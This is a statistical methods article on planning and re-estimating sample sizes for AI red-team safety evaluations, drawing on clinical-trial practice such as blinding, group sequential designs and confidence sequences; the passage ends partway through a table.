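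Evaluation software usually displays each system's results as they arrive, which defeats the purpose of removing the labels. The E20 draft published by FDA addresses a similar problem in open-label trials, where patients and doctors know who is receiving which treatment. It strongly recommends that participants, investigators and the sponsor still not see accumulating results summarised by treatment group. A red team can follow this advice by switching off the display until the final analysis. Rules that use the interim difference, such as those based on conditional power (the chance of a significant final result given the data so far), need further precautions.

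### Type I error, power and the size of the first stage

If the two systems are equally safe, a high pooled rate is equally likely whichever system is ahead by chance. Choosing the sample size from the pooled rate therefore favours neither system. Xu and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the Type I error rate approaches its intended level as the samples grow. Their result covers success rates, averages and counts.

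For smaller samples, Baumann and colleagues calculated the error rates of a binary comparison exactly. Their example was a trial designed to detect a difference of 20 percentage points with 80% power and a one-sided Type I error of 2.5%. Its first stage had 62 patients in total, half the number required at a pooled rate of 20%. The Type I error slightly exceeded 2.5% at some pooled rates, as it did with a fixed design, because the usual chi-squared test is approximate. Testing at the 2.32% level kept the true error at or below 2.5% for all pooled rates. The power stayed close to 80% for most pooled rates and exceeded it near 0% and 100%. With a fixed sample size, the power could be much too high or too low if the initial guess of the pooled rate was wrong.

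The final sample size would vary considerably at a true pooled rate of 20%, which requires 124 patients. Half of the trials would end with between 108 and 138, and a few with as many as 190. At a true rate of 50%, the middle half would end with between 196 and 200. The spread is small there because p(1 − p) is almost flat near 50%.

Blinding helps control Type I error even when the statistician needs only the variance. In 100,000 simulated trials with continuous outcomes and a first stage of 50 per group, Xu and colleagues found a Type I error of 2.49% with the blinded estimate and 2.69% with an estimate that used the group labels, compared with an intended level of 2.5%. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* (2022) also found that unblinded estimates raised the Type I error of a conventional test in trials that used interim data to choose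 between outcomes.

The same simulations by Xu and colleagues show the effect of a small first stage. About 63 people per group would have been enough for 80% power.

| First stage, per group | Average final size, per group | Standard deviation of final size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 31 | 74.6% |
| 10 | 67 | 22 | 77.7% |
| 50 | 67 | 9 | 80.4% |

All three designs used the same number of people on average, but the designs with small first stages had lower power. This is because studies that end up too small lose more power than studies that end up too large gain.

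The 5-point comparison shows the same pattern. At a true pooled rate of 20%, a first stage of 280 prompts per system will usually lead to a final size between about 870 and 1,120, and even 870 gives 74% power. A first stage of 50 per system could lead to anything from 670 to 1,260, and 670 gives only 63% power. Baumann and colleagues suggest a first stage of a quarter, half or three quarters of the planned total. If the first stage is too large, the evaluator may already have run more prompts than necessary. With 280 per system, this happens only if the pooled rate is below about 4.7%.

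An evaluator who cannot run a large first stage can plan more cautiously. In *Blinded sample size re-estimation accounting for uncertainty in mid-trial estimation*, Maeda and Hattori (2026) replace the estimated variance with an upper confidence limit and describe how to choose the confidence level so that the study reaches its target power. Using an 80% upper limit for the pooled rate raises the total from 1,005 to about 1,057 after a first stage of 280 per system, and to about 1,125 after a first stage of 50.

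For continuous scores, Xu and colleagues recommend a robust variance estimate, which gives outliers less weight and makes the final sample size more stable. But it can also make the study too small. When 10% of one group had much more variable outcomes and the first stage had 50 people per group, the robust estimate reduced the average sample size from 114 to 76 per group and power from 80% to 64%. In a red-team evaluation, the extreme scores may be the few responses that give real help with a harmful task. The ordinary variance is better if the final analysis will compare ordinary averages.

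### Giving both systems the same prompts

The evaluator can often save runs by giving every prompt to both systems. If each system runs each prompt once, only the prompts on which they disagree affect the estimated difference. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, compares the number of prompts on which only the first system fails with the number on which only the second does. The required number of prompts is

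n = (1.96 × √D + 0.842 × √(D − δ²))² / δ²

where D is the share of prompts on which the systems disagree. For a difference of 5 points, a disagreement of 10% requires about 312 prompts, and a disagreement of 20% about 626.

Suppose attacks succeed on 12.5% of prompts against one system and 7.5% against the other, and 5% of prompts succeed against both. The outcomes then differ on 10% of prompts, and the paired comparison needs 624 runs. Using separate prompts for each system would take 1,130 runs. If success against one system does not help predict success against the other, pairing saves no runs. The disagreement would then be about 18%, and the comparison would need 567 prompts, each run against both systems. The evaluator would still write only half as many prompts as with separate sets.

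D is the nuisance parameter here, and evaluators will rarely know it beforehand, even if they know both systems' success rates well. The interim look works as before. Suppose the evaluator guesses that D is 10% and plans 312 prompts, with a first stage of 150. The script finds that the systems disagree on 30 of those 150 prompts, or 20%, so the new total is 626. Since 150 prompts give only a rough estimate of D, the new total could easily have been anywhere from 425 to 825.

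The number of disagreements reveals less about the difference between the models than the pooled rate does. The 30 disagreements could be split evenly or could all favor either model, so the statistician learns only that the observed difference cannot exceed 20 points. Even a statistician who knows the old model's success rate cannot work out the difference, as long as the script keeps the pooled rate hidden.

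The Type I error is also easier to control. If the systems have equal success rates, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The number of disagreements at the interim look determines how many more prompts the evaluator runs, but does not affect which system each disagreement favors. If the prompts are drawn independently, the exact version of McNemar's test, which compares the split with fair coin tosses, therefore keeps its Type I error at or below 5% whatever rule the evaluator uses to recalculate the sample size from D.

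Sometimes a simple upper limit makes the interim look unnecessary. The disagreement rate cannot be more than twice the pooled rate, so an evaluator who is confident that the pooled rate is at most 10% can plan for 20% disagreement, which requires 626 prompts. If the evaluator can run that many, a fixed design is simpler.

### Repeated runs and the intraclass correlation

When each prompt runs several times, the recalculation also has to account for clustering. If the two systems receive different prompts, the number of prompts per system is

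n = 2 × (B + W/m) × (1.96 + 0.842)² / δ²

where B and W are the variances between and within prompts and m is the number of runs per prompt. For a pooled rate of 10%, an intraclass correlation of 0.3 and ten runs per prompt, the formula gives about 210 prompts per system.

If m stays the same, the statistician can replace B + W/m with the variance of the prompt averages, pooled across both systems. In a paired design, the statistician squares the difference between the two systems' averages for each prompt, then averages the squares across prompts. Squaring removes the sign, so the result doesn't show which system is ahead. With one run per prompt, this average is D.

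Changing m after the look requires an estimate of the intraclass correlation, which can be very imprecise if there are few prompts. For N prompts with m runs each, its standard error is approximately

(1 − ρ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] × √(2 / (m(m − 1)(N − 1)))

where ρ is the true intraclass correlation. The table applies this to the example with ten runs per prompt, and shows how errors in ρ alone would change the recalculated total if the success rate were known to be 10%.

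| Prompts at the interim look, both systems together | Likely range of the estimated intraclass correlation | Recalculated prompts per system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 to 0.47 | 121 to 298 |
| 50 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 154 to 264 |
| 200 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 182 to 237 |

These ranges are probably too narrow for red-team data. The formula assumes normally distributed outcomes, and estimates from yes-or-no outcomes vary more when a few prompts account for most of the successes.

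Cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals or clinics to a treatment, have the same problem. *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a trial on severe bleeding after childbirth in 80 health facilities. At the halfway point, the trial would have data on 165,120 births. If the estimated intraclass correlation were 0.05, its 95% interval would still run from 0.035 to 0.065. This imprecision matters because a small change in the correlation greatly changes the required size. If 2% of births had the outcome, the trial would need 72 facilities at a correlation of 0.02 and 132 at a correlation of 0.05.

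Hemming and colleagues question whether re-estimation is useful under these conditions. In their plan, the trial's monitoring committee receives the estimates, their uncertainty and the power under a range of plausible values, then considers asking for more facilities. They also note that trials with fewer than about 40 clusters may need small-sample corrections. AI evaluators can usually add prompts more easily than a trial can add facilities, but if the real clusters are 20 attack techniques, even thousands of prompts will not provide a precise estimate.

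Other trials have used simpler rules. *Electronic monitoring of symptoms and syndromes associated with cancer* assumed an intraclass correlation of 0.05 and planned an interim look after 100 patients. The researchers would adjust the sample size only if the estimate was at least 1.5 times the assumed value. This threshold keeps small chance fluctuations from changing the budget, but it also means the sample size can only grow.

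A trial of treatment choices for low back pain shows the risk of reducing the sample too readily. Its researchers had planned for a correlation of 0.05. *Correction*, a published change to the trial's protocol, explains that they found an estimate close to zero after 40 participants and then assumed 0.01, which gave a total of 158. At 0.05, the total would have been about 205. With only 40 participants, the standard error of the estimate would have been at least 0.07 however the participants were divided among therapists, so the data could not distinguish 0.01 from 0.05. The researchers also cited past experience that such correlations are small, which supported the change much better than the interim estimate did.

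Hemming and colleagues point out that re-estimating several nuisance parameters at once can raise the Type I error further. The increase may be modest. *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials* re-estimates both outcome variance and disease prevalence, and the highest Type I error in its simulations, without any correction, was 5.64%.

### Showing that a new model is no less safe

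To show that a new model is no less safe than the previous one, a developer needs a non-inferiority test. The test starts by assuming that the new model's attack success rate is higher by at least a chosen margin, and rejects this assumption if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is below the margin. A Type I error now means accepting a less safe model as equally safe.

If both models have a true success rate of 10% and each prompt goes to one model, a margin of 5 points requires about 565 prompts per model for 80% power, and a margin of 2 points requires about 3,530. The evaluator should therefore choose the margin before the interim look, rather than widen it afterward to fit the budget.

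Re-estimating the sample size can restore power that a non-inferiority study would lose to a wrong planning assumption. *Sample Size Reestimation in Non-Inferiority Trials* (Friede and Kieser, 2008) gives the example of a blood pressure trial with a margin of 10 points. Its planners expected 70% of patients to respond and calculated a total sample size of 660, but only 42% responded, so the power was about 75% instead of 80%. Blinded re-estimation would have increased the total to about 754 on average and brought the power to 79.7%.

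The E20 draft warns that the usual analysis can then produce too many Type I errors, and gives the example of a trial with a continuous outcome. *Blinded sample size reassessment in non-inferiority and equivalence trials* (Friede and Kieser, 2003) cautions that using only blinded data does not by itself resolve regulators' concerns about these errors.

Glimm, Yau and Woehling (2019), in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing*, explain how re-estimating sample size from pooled scores can favour a finding of equivalence. Suppose evaluators score responses for harmfulness, and the new model's true average is worse by exactly the equivalence margin. The variance of the pooled scores includes the gap between the two models' averages. If the averages happen to be close together in the first stage, the pooled variance is small, so the study stays small and the misleadingly small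 gap keeps most of its influence on the final result. If the averages are far apart, the pooled variance is large, and the additional runs dilute the effect of that large gap. In a test for any difference, the null hypothesis is that the true gap is zero. Chance gaps of the same size in either direction then increase the variance equally, so the pooled variance does not favour either conclusion.

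In one set of simulations by Glimm and colleagues, the first stage had 15 people per group and the margin equaled the standard deviation. The Type I error rate was 5.83% instead of the intended 5%. In 2.3% of the simulations, the pooled variance was so low that the study ended after the first stage, and 46% of these led to the wrong conclusion. Across all margins, the highest error rate they found was 6.26% with a first stage of 10 people per group and 5.18% with 80.

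Glimm and colleagues recommend a first stage of at least 15 per group, a minimum total of at least twice the first stage, and a maximum total of no more than three times the first stage. With these limits, the type I error rate stayed within 5.3%. The minimum is particularly useful because it prevents the study from ending right after a lucky first stage. Testing at a stricter significance level also controls the error rate. In a depression trial example, Friede and Kieser tested at 2.36% to keep the actual rate at 2.5%.

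The problem is smaller for success rates. *Blinded Sample Size Reestimation in Non-Inferiority Trials with Binary Endpoints* (Friede, Mitchell and Müller-Velten, 2007) compared fixed and re-estimated designs. Baumann and colleagues summarise it as finding that re-estimation generally did not increase Type I error further. When successes are uncommon, a weak form of the same effect remains. The less safe model's results vary more, so a low pooled rate is slightly more likely when that model has had unusually few successes by chance. For true rates of 10% and 15% and a margin of 5 points, a rough calculation suggests that this raises the Type I error rate only from 2.5% to 2.53%.

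Paired non-inferiority tests require more care because the coin-toss argument no longer applies. If the new model is truly worse by the margin, most disagreements count against it, so a first stage with few disagreements is also likely to show a small difference. With a true disagreement rate of 10% and a margin of 5 points, the same rough calculation gives a Type I error of about 2.7% instead of 2.5%. The evaluator can reduce this excess error by allowing the sample size only to increase. Before choosing the significance level, the evaluator should also simulate the complete procedure with the new model set exactly at the margin.

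## Changing the sample size after seeing the difference

Blinded re-estimation can correct a wrong guess about the pooled rate, but not a wrong guess about the difference between systems. Suppose a team wants to show that a new safeguard lowers the attack success rate. It expects a pooled rate of 20% and a difference of 5 points, so it plans 1,000 prompts per system, each run once, for 80% power. If the safeguard lowers the rate by only 4 points, the power is 61%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,570 prompts per system.

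Halfway through, after 500 prompts per system, attacks have succeeded on 110 prompts with the old safeguard and 90 with the new one. The difference is 4 points with a standard error of 2.5 points, which is encouraging but not statistically significant. The team wants to pay for more prompts because it may otherwise miss a real improvement.

Changing the sample size after seeing the difference is riskier than changing it blinded, because the team knows which system is ahead. Part of that lead may be luck, and the team can keep the sample small to preserve a lucky result or enlarge it to dilute an unlucky one.

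### How the choice of size inflates Type I error

The z-score is the observed difference divided by its standard error, here 4/2.53 = 1.58. If the safeguards are equally good, the final z-score exceeds 1.96 in the new one's favour in 2.5% of studies, half of the usual two-sided 5%. With two stages of equal size, the final z-score is the sum of the two stages' z-scores divided by √2, so for it to reach 1.96, the second stage's z-score must be at least 2.77 minus the first stage's.

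The table shows what happens if the evaluator instead picks the second stage's size after seeing the first stage's results and then applies the usual test to all the data. The safeguards are equally good, so every significant result is a false positive.

| Interim z-score | Interim difference (points) | Chance of a false finding with 500 more prompts per system | Most favourable number of further prompts | Chance of a false finding with that number |
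|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7% | 20,800 | 2.6% |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.8% | 1,420 | 4.6% |
| 1.9 | 4.8 | 19% | 32 | 32% |

If the first 500 prompts go badly, the evaluator can run a second stage so long that those prompts become almost irrelevant, which is close to starting a new study. If they go well, a very short second stage leaves the lead nearly intact, and the evaluator can stop if the z-score already exceeds 1.96. Someone who always chose the most favourable size would report a false improvement in 6.2% of studies instead of 2.5%. The E20 draft published by FDA warns that the error can more than double in this way.

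Ordinary limits prevent most of this inflation. If the evaluator never shortens the study and doubles the total only when the interim z-score is between 0 and 1.2, the error rate rises to about 2.9%. Clinical trials have such limits anyway because they can't recruit 20,800 extra patients on short notice, but an automated red team might well run that many extra prompts, so it needs a written maximum sample size.

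### Conditional power

For a true difference δ, the conditional power (the chance of a significant final result given the data so far) is

conditional power = Φ(δ/SE₂ − (1.96 − w₁z₁)/w₂)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, z₁ is the interim z-score, and SE₂ is the standard error that the second stage would have on its own. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the square roots of the two stages' planned shares of the sample, here √0.5 each. The fraction is the z-score that the second stage must reach, which is 1.19 in the example.

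Conditional power depends on the true difference, δ. It is 65% if δ is the observed 4 points, 78% if δ is the 5 points assumed in the plan, and 12% if δ is zero.

*Conditional Power and Friends* (Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of choosing δ. Using the planned value ignores the interim data on the difference. Using the observed value treats a rough estimate as exact. In the example, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, and conditional power rises from 6% to 99% over that range. The third option, predictive power, averages conditional power over plausible differences, weighted by earlier knowledge and the interim data. Kunzmann and colleagues prefer it for monitoring a study, although the evaluator has to express that earlier knowledge as a probability distribution.

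Even so, many recalculation rules use the observed difference and extend the study until conditional power reaches 80%. With the test described next, the team would need 827 prompts per system in the second stage instead of 500.

### Combination tests

A combination test keeps Type I error at its planned level no matter how the evaluator chooses the size of the second stage. The evaluator tests each stage separately and combines the two results by a formula fixed before the first run. If the systems are equally safe, the second stage's z-score has the same distribution whether it comes from 100 new prompts or 10,000, so the choice of size cannot make a false finding more likely.

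In 1999, Cui, Hung and Wang proposed a version that keeps the stage weights from the original plan.

1. The protocol plans two equal stages, so each z-score gets a weight of √0.5, or 0.707.
2. The first stage gives a z-score of 1.58, and the team extends the second stage to 827 new prompts per system.
3. In the second stage, attacks succeed on 178 prompts with the old safeguard and 149 with the new one. The z-score for these prompts alone is 1.79.
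4. The combined z-score is 0.707 × 1.58 + 0.707 × 1.79 = 2.38. It exceeds 1.96, so the team can declare an improvement.

Bauer and Köhne's earlier test, from 1994, multiplies the one-sided p-values of the two stages. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no difference. Here the p-values are 0.057 and 0.037, and their product of 0.0021 is below the critical value of 0.0038. The evaluator has to choose one of these tests in advance because they can disagree.

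With fixed weights, each prompt in the enlarged second stage counts about 22% less than a prompt in the first, even though both provide the same amount of information. Some statisticians dislike this, and it wastes some data.

ICH recommends pre-specified weights because the test stays valid even if an independent committee departs from the planned rule. Berry Consultants (2025), a firm that designs adaptive trials, objected in its comments on the draft that methods allowing such flexibility can be so conservative that the adaptive design loses its efficiency. It wants committees to follow the rule unless they have a strong reason not to. The objection is stronger in AI testing, where a script can apply the rule exactly and fewer unexpected medical problems require judgement.

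The same reasoning covers unplanned changes. Kunzmann and colleagues describe a conditional error principle, under which an evaluator may redesign the rest of a study if, given the data so far, the new design has no greater chance of a false finding than the old one. In the example, that limit is 12%. Kunzmann and colleagues would reserve such redesigns for operational problems or new evidence from outside the study, and plan all other changes beforehand.

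### The promising zone

*Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising* (Mehta and Pocock, 2011) describes a design that increases the sample size, up to a maximum, only when conditional power at the interim analysis falls in a middle range called the promising zone. If conditional power is below that range, the study continues at its planned size because extra data would probably not rescue the result. If conditional power is above it, the study does not need more data.

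The design can use the conventional test on all the data without the inflation described above, because within the promising zone that test becomes stricter as the study grows. In the example, the second stage needed a z-score of 1.19 at the original size. With 827 prompts per system it needs 1.25, because the larger second stage reduces the weight of the favorable first-stage result. Chen, DeMets and Lan showed in 2004 that increasing the sample size does not cause this inflation if conditional power at the observed difference is at least 50%. The lower limit can be about 36% if the interim look comes halfway through and the final sample is at most twice the planned total. With that limit, the promising zone in the example runs from 3.0 to 4.6 points.

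Since the fixed-weight test still requires only 1.19, it detects real differences more often than the conventional test. Shi, Lin and He (2026), in *Adaptive Sample Size Using a Totality of Evidence Approach*, cite a recent study that found the fixed-weight test uniformly more powerful within the zone. A team that has software for the analysis has little reason to accept the conventional test's lower power, even though that test is easier to explain.

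### The case for group sequential designs

In a group sequential design, the evaluator sets a maximum sample size and schedules several looks at the data in advance, and stops early if the difference passes a strict threshold. The evaluator divides the permitted Type I error among the looks. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming design with two equally spaced looks, the z-score thresholds are 2.80 and 1.98. The second is barely above the 1.96 used for a single test because the first look uses so little of the error. The evaluator can plan for the smallest difference worth detecting and usually stop early if the true difference is larger.

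Jennison and Turnbull (2015), in *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials*, found two weaknesses in the promising zone. The greatest gains in power per added observation tend to lie outside the zone where the conventional test is safe. Aiming for a fixed conditional power also produces large sample size increases over a narrow range of results, which is less efficient than moderate increases over a wider range. In the red-team example, an interim difference of 3.0 points would add no prompts, while 3.1 points would add 1,000 per system, even though the evidence is almost the same.

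The overall gain is small too. If the true difference is 4 points, the promising zone with fixed weights raises the power from 61% to about 66% and the average sample size from 1,000 to about 1,120 prompts per system. A fixed study of 1,120 prompts per system has the same power.

Anderson and Pedley (2026), in *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign*, reached a similar result for a trial with a continuous outcome. Their basic group sequential design had 80% power for an effect of 0.33 standard deviations but only 63% for 0.27. Three re-estimation rules based on conditional power raised power for the smaller effect to about 69%, and one of them could double the planned maximum of 306 patients. A group sequential design with a maximum of 366 patients had nearly the same power. None of these designs had the smallest average sample size for every true effect. Reaching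 80% power for the smaller effect required a maximum of 570 patients.

Kunzmann and colleagues showed that a simple rule for re-estimating sample size can reduce a study's power. They began with a fixed study of 79 people and 80% power, then added an interim look after 26 people and chose the remaining sample size to give 80% predictive power. The average sample size fell to 49.5, but overall power fell to 72%, because the rule stopped the study whenever reaching the target would have required more than 160 people. A two-stage design optimised from the start kept 80% power with an average of 56.4 people. It let predictive power drop as low as 40% after weak interim results, when reaching 80% would have required too many more people.

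Supporters of the promising zone answer that designs should not be judged on average sample size alone. Mehta and Pocock say its real benefit is that sponsors can commit resources in stages, starting with a small study. In an interview published by the trial software company Cytel, Mehta says that many sponsors would add patients only if they were guaranteed a minimum conditional power, such as 80%. Under a group sequential design, they have to agree to the maximum sample size at the start. Jennison and Turnbull accept that the broad framework is valuable if planners avoid its pitfalls, and *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) calls the relative efficiency of the two approaches an open question that depends on the case.

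The argument about staged funding is reasonable, but it concerns how organisations approve budgets. An evaluator who already has permission to run 2,000 prompts per system gains little from pretending that the limit is 1,000. The original plan should be sized to detect a difference of 4 points if that difference matters, and if it doesn't, a promising interim result of 4 points is a poor reason to extend the study. ICH makes the related point that a larger sample can make a trial's effect statistically significant even when it is weaker than the planners had hoped.

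### When results arrive in minutes

Much of the argument for a single interim look in clinical trials comes from slow data. Patients keep enrolling while researchers clean the interim results and convene a committee. Anderson and Pedley assume that 75 join during this delay. These patients reduce the savings from early stopping, and conditional power designs were partly a response to that problem.

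Prompts do not have to be recruited and do not drop out, and an evaluation script can pause after any of them, analyse the results in seconds and continue. Frequent looks are therefore easy to carry out, but the analysis still has to correct for them. Using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 at each of five evenly spaced looks raises the two-sided Type I error from 5% to 14%, and using it at ten raises the error to 19%.

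The next table gives a corrected plan with five looks for the red-team example. The plan uses O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds and has 80% power to detect a difference of 4 points.

| Prompts per system | Required z-score | Required difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | 4.56 | 14.4 |
| 646 | 3.23 | 7.2 |
| 969 | 2.63 | 4.8 |
| 1,292 | 2.28 | 3.6 |
| 1,615 | 2.04 | 2.9 |

A fixed study would need 1,570 prompts per system. The five-look plan can need up to 45 more, but it averages about 1,280 if the true difference is 4 points and about 1,120 if it is 5. This makes it a better default for automated tests than a single look followed by an extension. Teams that want to check the results after every prompt can use intervals that remain valid under continuous monitoring.

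The plan can also include a futility rule, which calls for stopping when success is unlikely. ICH prefers nonbinding futility rules, which researchers may override without raising the Type I error. Stopping for futility does not show that the two safeguards are equally good.

If an interim analysis includes only the runs that have finished by a given time, quick runs will be overrepresented. An agent that refuses may finish in seconds, while one that carries out a harmful task may work for hours, so the interim success rate would be too low. The evaluator can avoid this by shuffling the prompts before the campaign, so that each batch contains a random mix, and waiting until every run in a batch is complete before analysing it.

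A single unblinded recalculation is still useful when data are expensive or slow to produce. If specialists charge for each transcript they grade, or an agent task takes a day to build, an organisation may prefer to approve a first stage and decide on further funding later, and the fixed-weight test suits that approach.

### Testing several harm categories

Red-team campaigns often divide prompts into categories such as cyberattacks, fraud and self-harm. If a team tests ten categories separately at the 5% level and the results are independent, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference. With five uncorrected looks at each category, the chance rises to 78%.

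The simplest correction is to divide the allowed false-positive rate among the categories, then divide each category's share among the looks at its data. With ten categories, testing each at a two-sided level of 0.5% keeps the overall chance of any false finding at or below 5%. Each category then needs about 70% more prompts than it would at a 5% level to have the same power.

Extending only the most promising category makes the problem worse unless the analysis accounts for how that category was chosen. Suppose there are ten categories with 100 prompts per system in each, a success rate of 20%, and no real differences between the systems. The largest interim difference in the new safeguard's favour will average almost 9 percentage points. If the team adds prompts to that category and reports the combined result, some of this chance difference will remain. Estimating the difference separately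 from the new prompts avoids the problem.

Shi and colleagues tested a different approach for trials in rare diseases, where researchers measure several outcomes and no single one captures the benefit. They average the test statistics and test the overall effect once, so they don't need to correct for multiple outcomes. In their simulations, recalculating the sample size from conditional power gave higher power than putting the interim estimates into the ordinary sample size formula, but it often needed more patients and reached the maximum sample size more often. Averaging has a weakness for AI safeguards, because a drop in successful fraud attempts could hide a rise in successful cyberattacks.

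A developer may instead want to claim that a new model is no less safe in any category. If every category has to pass its own non-inferiority test, running each test at the usual significance level controls the Type I error of the whole claim, because a false claim requires a truly worse category to pass its test. However, requiring every category to pass reduces power. With ten independent tests at 80% power each, an equally safe model has only an 11% chance of passing all of them. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many prompts in every category.

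### Bias in the reported rate

A valid test can still give a biased estimate. In the two-look group sequential design, the team may stop at the 500-prompt interim look only if the observed difference is at least 7.1 points. If the true difference is 5 points, about a fifth of campaigns will stop there, and they will report an average difference of 8.5 points. Across all campaigns, including those that continue, the average reported difference is about 5.4 points.

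Extensions can bias a single success rate as well. A developer might run 500 prompts, stop if the success rate is below 20%, and run another 500 if it is above. The second batch tends to pull high early results back toward the true rate, but low early results are reported without that correction. If the true rate is 20%, the reported rate therefore averages 19.6%, or 18.9% with stages of 50 prompts. Confidence intervals that ignore the stopping rule can also have the wrong coverage.

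ICH expects little or no bias in the main estimate of a confirmatory trial and prefers adjusted estimates where they exist. Berry Consultants responds that the bias is often too small to threaten a trial's conclusions, and that planners should measure it by simulation before choosing a special method. The 0.4-point bias in the larger example supports this view, because chance variation is several times greater. The 3.5-point overstatement in campaigns that stop early is more serious, especially if a developer quotes the inflated figure in a safety report.

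AI evaluators can easily remedy this by running a fixed number of new prompts after stopping and reporting the difference in those prompts as the estimate. The new data cannot have influenced the decision to stop. Evaluators can still use the original data to support the claim that a difference exists. They should also report the original estimate, much as ICH asks sponsors to report both the interim analysis and the analysis of all available data.

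### Who should see the interim results

In the example, the recalculation rule turned an interim difference of 4 points into a second stage of 827 prompts per system. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the difference from 827. ICH warns that such knowledge can change how people run a trial, in ways that no analysis can correct. Red-team staff might put less effort into attacking a safeguard that seems to be performing better, and graders might judge unclear responses more leniently.

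A rule with only a few possible sample sizes reveals less about the difference. For example, the team could add 500 prompts per system if the difference is between 3.0 and 4.6 points, and otherwise keep the original plan. Staff would still learn that the result was promising, but not the exact figure. Anderson and Pedley examined a design with a single enlarged sample size, and it performed about as well as rules with many possible sizes. ICH also suggests keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document and not telling trial sites the new overall target. In an AI evaluation, the script can store the target without showing it to staff, although progress bars and computing bills may reveal it.

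Under the ICH draft, a separate statistical group prepares the unblinded results for a trial's independent committee. The sponsor normally receives only the committee's recommendation, such as to continue or use a particular sample size. If some of the sponsor's staff need to see the unblinded results, the plan should justify their access, keep them separate from the people running the trial, and record who saw what.

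This separation is hard to achieve when the developer tests its own model. The developer owns the logs, may employ the graders, has a commercial interest in the result and can decide when to release the model. An outside evaluator offers the best protection if it controls both the script and the interim data. Failing that, a separate internal team can run the analysis and pass on only the decision to stop, continue or extend, with an access log that outsiders can inspect later.

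Keeping the interim success rates secret should not delay the response to a dangerous finding. If one transcript contains working instructions for a serious attack, the people responsible for safety need to see it immediately. They can receive that transcript without the success rates. The protocol should name who decides whether to pause the campaign.

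## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Many evaluations estimate a single quantity rather than test for a difference. A developer may want to know the attack success rate to within 5 percentage points, or the average harmfulness score to within 3 points. The evaluator can then keep running batches of prompts until the confidence interval is narrow enough, which amounts to re-estimating the sample size after every batch.

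In the earlier example, the score has a true standard deviation of 12 and the target half-width is 3 points. After each batch, the evaluator calculates the standard deviation s of all the scores so far, and stops once the number of runs reaches (1.96 × s/3)². Stein's procedure estimates the standard deviation only once, so a pilot of 20 could lead to anywhere from 33 to 122 runs in total. Repeated estimation corrects early errors, so if the evaluator checks after every run, about 95% of campaigns will end after roughly 40 to 84 runs, closer to the 62 that a known standard deviation would require. If each prompt runs several times, the same rule applies to the prompt averages.

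### What repeated checking does to an interval

An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at a sample size chosen in advance. If the evaluator computes the interval at 50 evenly spaced points during data collection, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 32%. If the evaluator kept checking forever, a miss would be certain. But a campaign reports only one interval, and the chance that it misses depends on how the evaluator decides when to stop.

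Stopping rules based on where the interval lies cause the most errors. Suppose the true success rate is exactly 10%, and a developer stops as soon as the whole interval lies below 10%. This happens 2.5% of the time with a single planned look and about 16% of the time with 50 looks.

A rule based only on the interval's width is much safer. With normally distributed scores, it is no more likely to stop at a high average than at a low one, for the same reason as in Stein's procedure. In the example above, the interval's coverage would still be about 94%. Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that coverage under such a rule approaches its nominal level as the target width shrinks.

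Stopping at a target precision works slightly less well for success rates because the width of the confidence interval depends on the rate itself. With a true rate of 20% and a target half-width of 5 points, the reported rate will average about 0.2 points too low, which is small compared with the standard error of 2.6 points. When the rate is near zero, the rule can end a campaign merely because few successes have appeared yet.

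Other shortcuts can reduce coverage more than repeated looks at the data do. *CELEUS* (2026) tested Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups test cases as results arrive so that it needs fewer cases. When Cer-Eval stopped at a total interval width of 5 points, its 95% intervals missed the true value in 16.1% of simulated trials. It used the same data to choose the groups and calculate the intervals, but its theory covered only groups fixed in advance.

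### Confidence sequences and what they cost

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long the series runs. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that with ordinary intervals, the 95% applies only to each sample size separately. A confidence sequence therefore lets the evaluator check the results after every run and stop for any reason, including an alarming result or an exhausted budget.

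Confidence sequences go back to Darling and Robbins in 1967 but remained a niche subject until around 2017, according to *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference SAVI*. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) developed versions that need only weak assumptions about the data and whose widths still shrink to zero as the sample grows.

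An evaluator can build a confidence sequence from imaginary bets. To test whether the success rate is 50%, a gambler starts with $1 and, before every run, bets half of the current fortune on failure at even odds. Each failure multiplies the fortune by 1.5, and each success halves it. If the rate is 50%, the gambler expects no gain, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to one in 20. Eight failures in a row would turn $1 into $25.63, so the evaluator could then rule out 50%. The evaluator runs a similar game for every possible rate, and the interval consists of the rates that remain. The gamblers can adjust their bets based on past results, which makes the intervals narrower.

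A simpler construction divides the 5% error among all possible sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work internally, gives the half-width after n runs as

√(ln(2/aₙ) / (2n)), where aₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

The first run is allowed a 3.0% chance of error, the second 0.8%, and so on, so that the infinite series adds up to 5%. This formula assumes only that the results are independent and lie between 0 and 1, but its intervals are very wide.

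Much narrower intervals are possible if the evaluator accepts an approximation that improves with sample size, as ordinary intervals do. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) develops such a sequence, whose width depends on the variance observed in the data. Its half-width is

s × √( 2(nr + 1)/(n²r) × ln(√(nr + 1)/0.05) )

where s is the standard deviation so far and r is a constant set before the campaign. Setting r to 8.8 divided by the expected sample size makes the interval narrowest, relative to an ordinary one, near that size.

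The table shows how many runs an evaluator needs for a half-width of 5 points at a true success rate of 20%, with each prompt run once. The planned looks use Pocock's method, a group sequential design with the same threshold at every look.

| When the evaluator may stop | Standard errors on each side | Runs needed |
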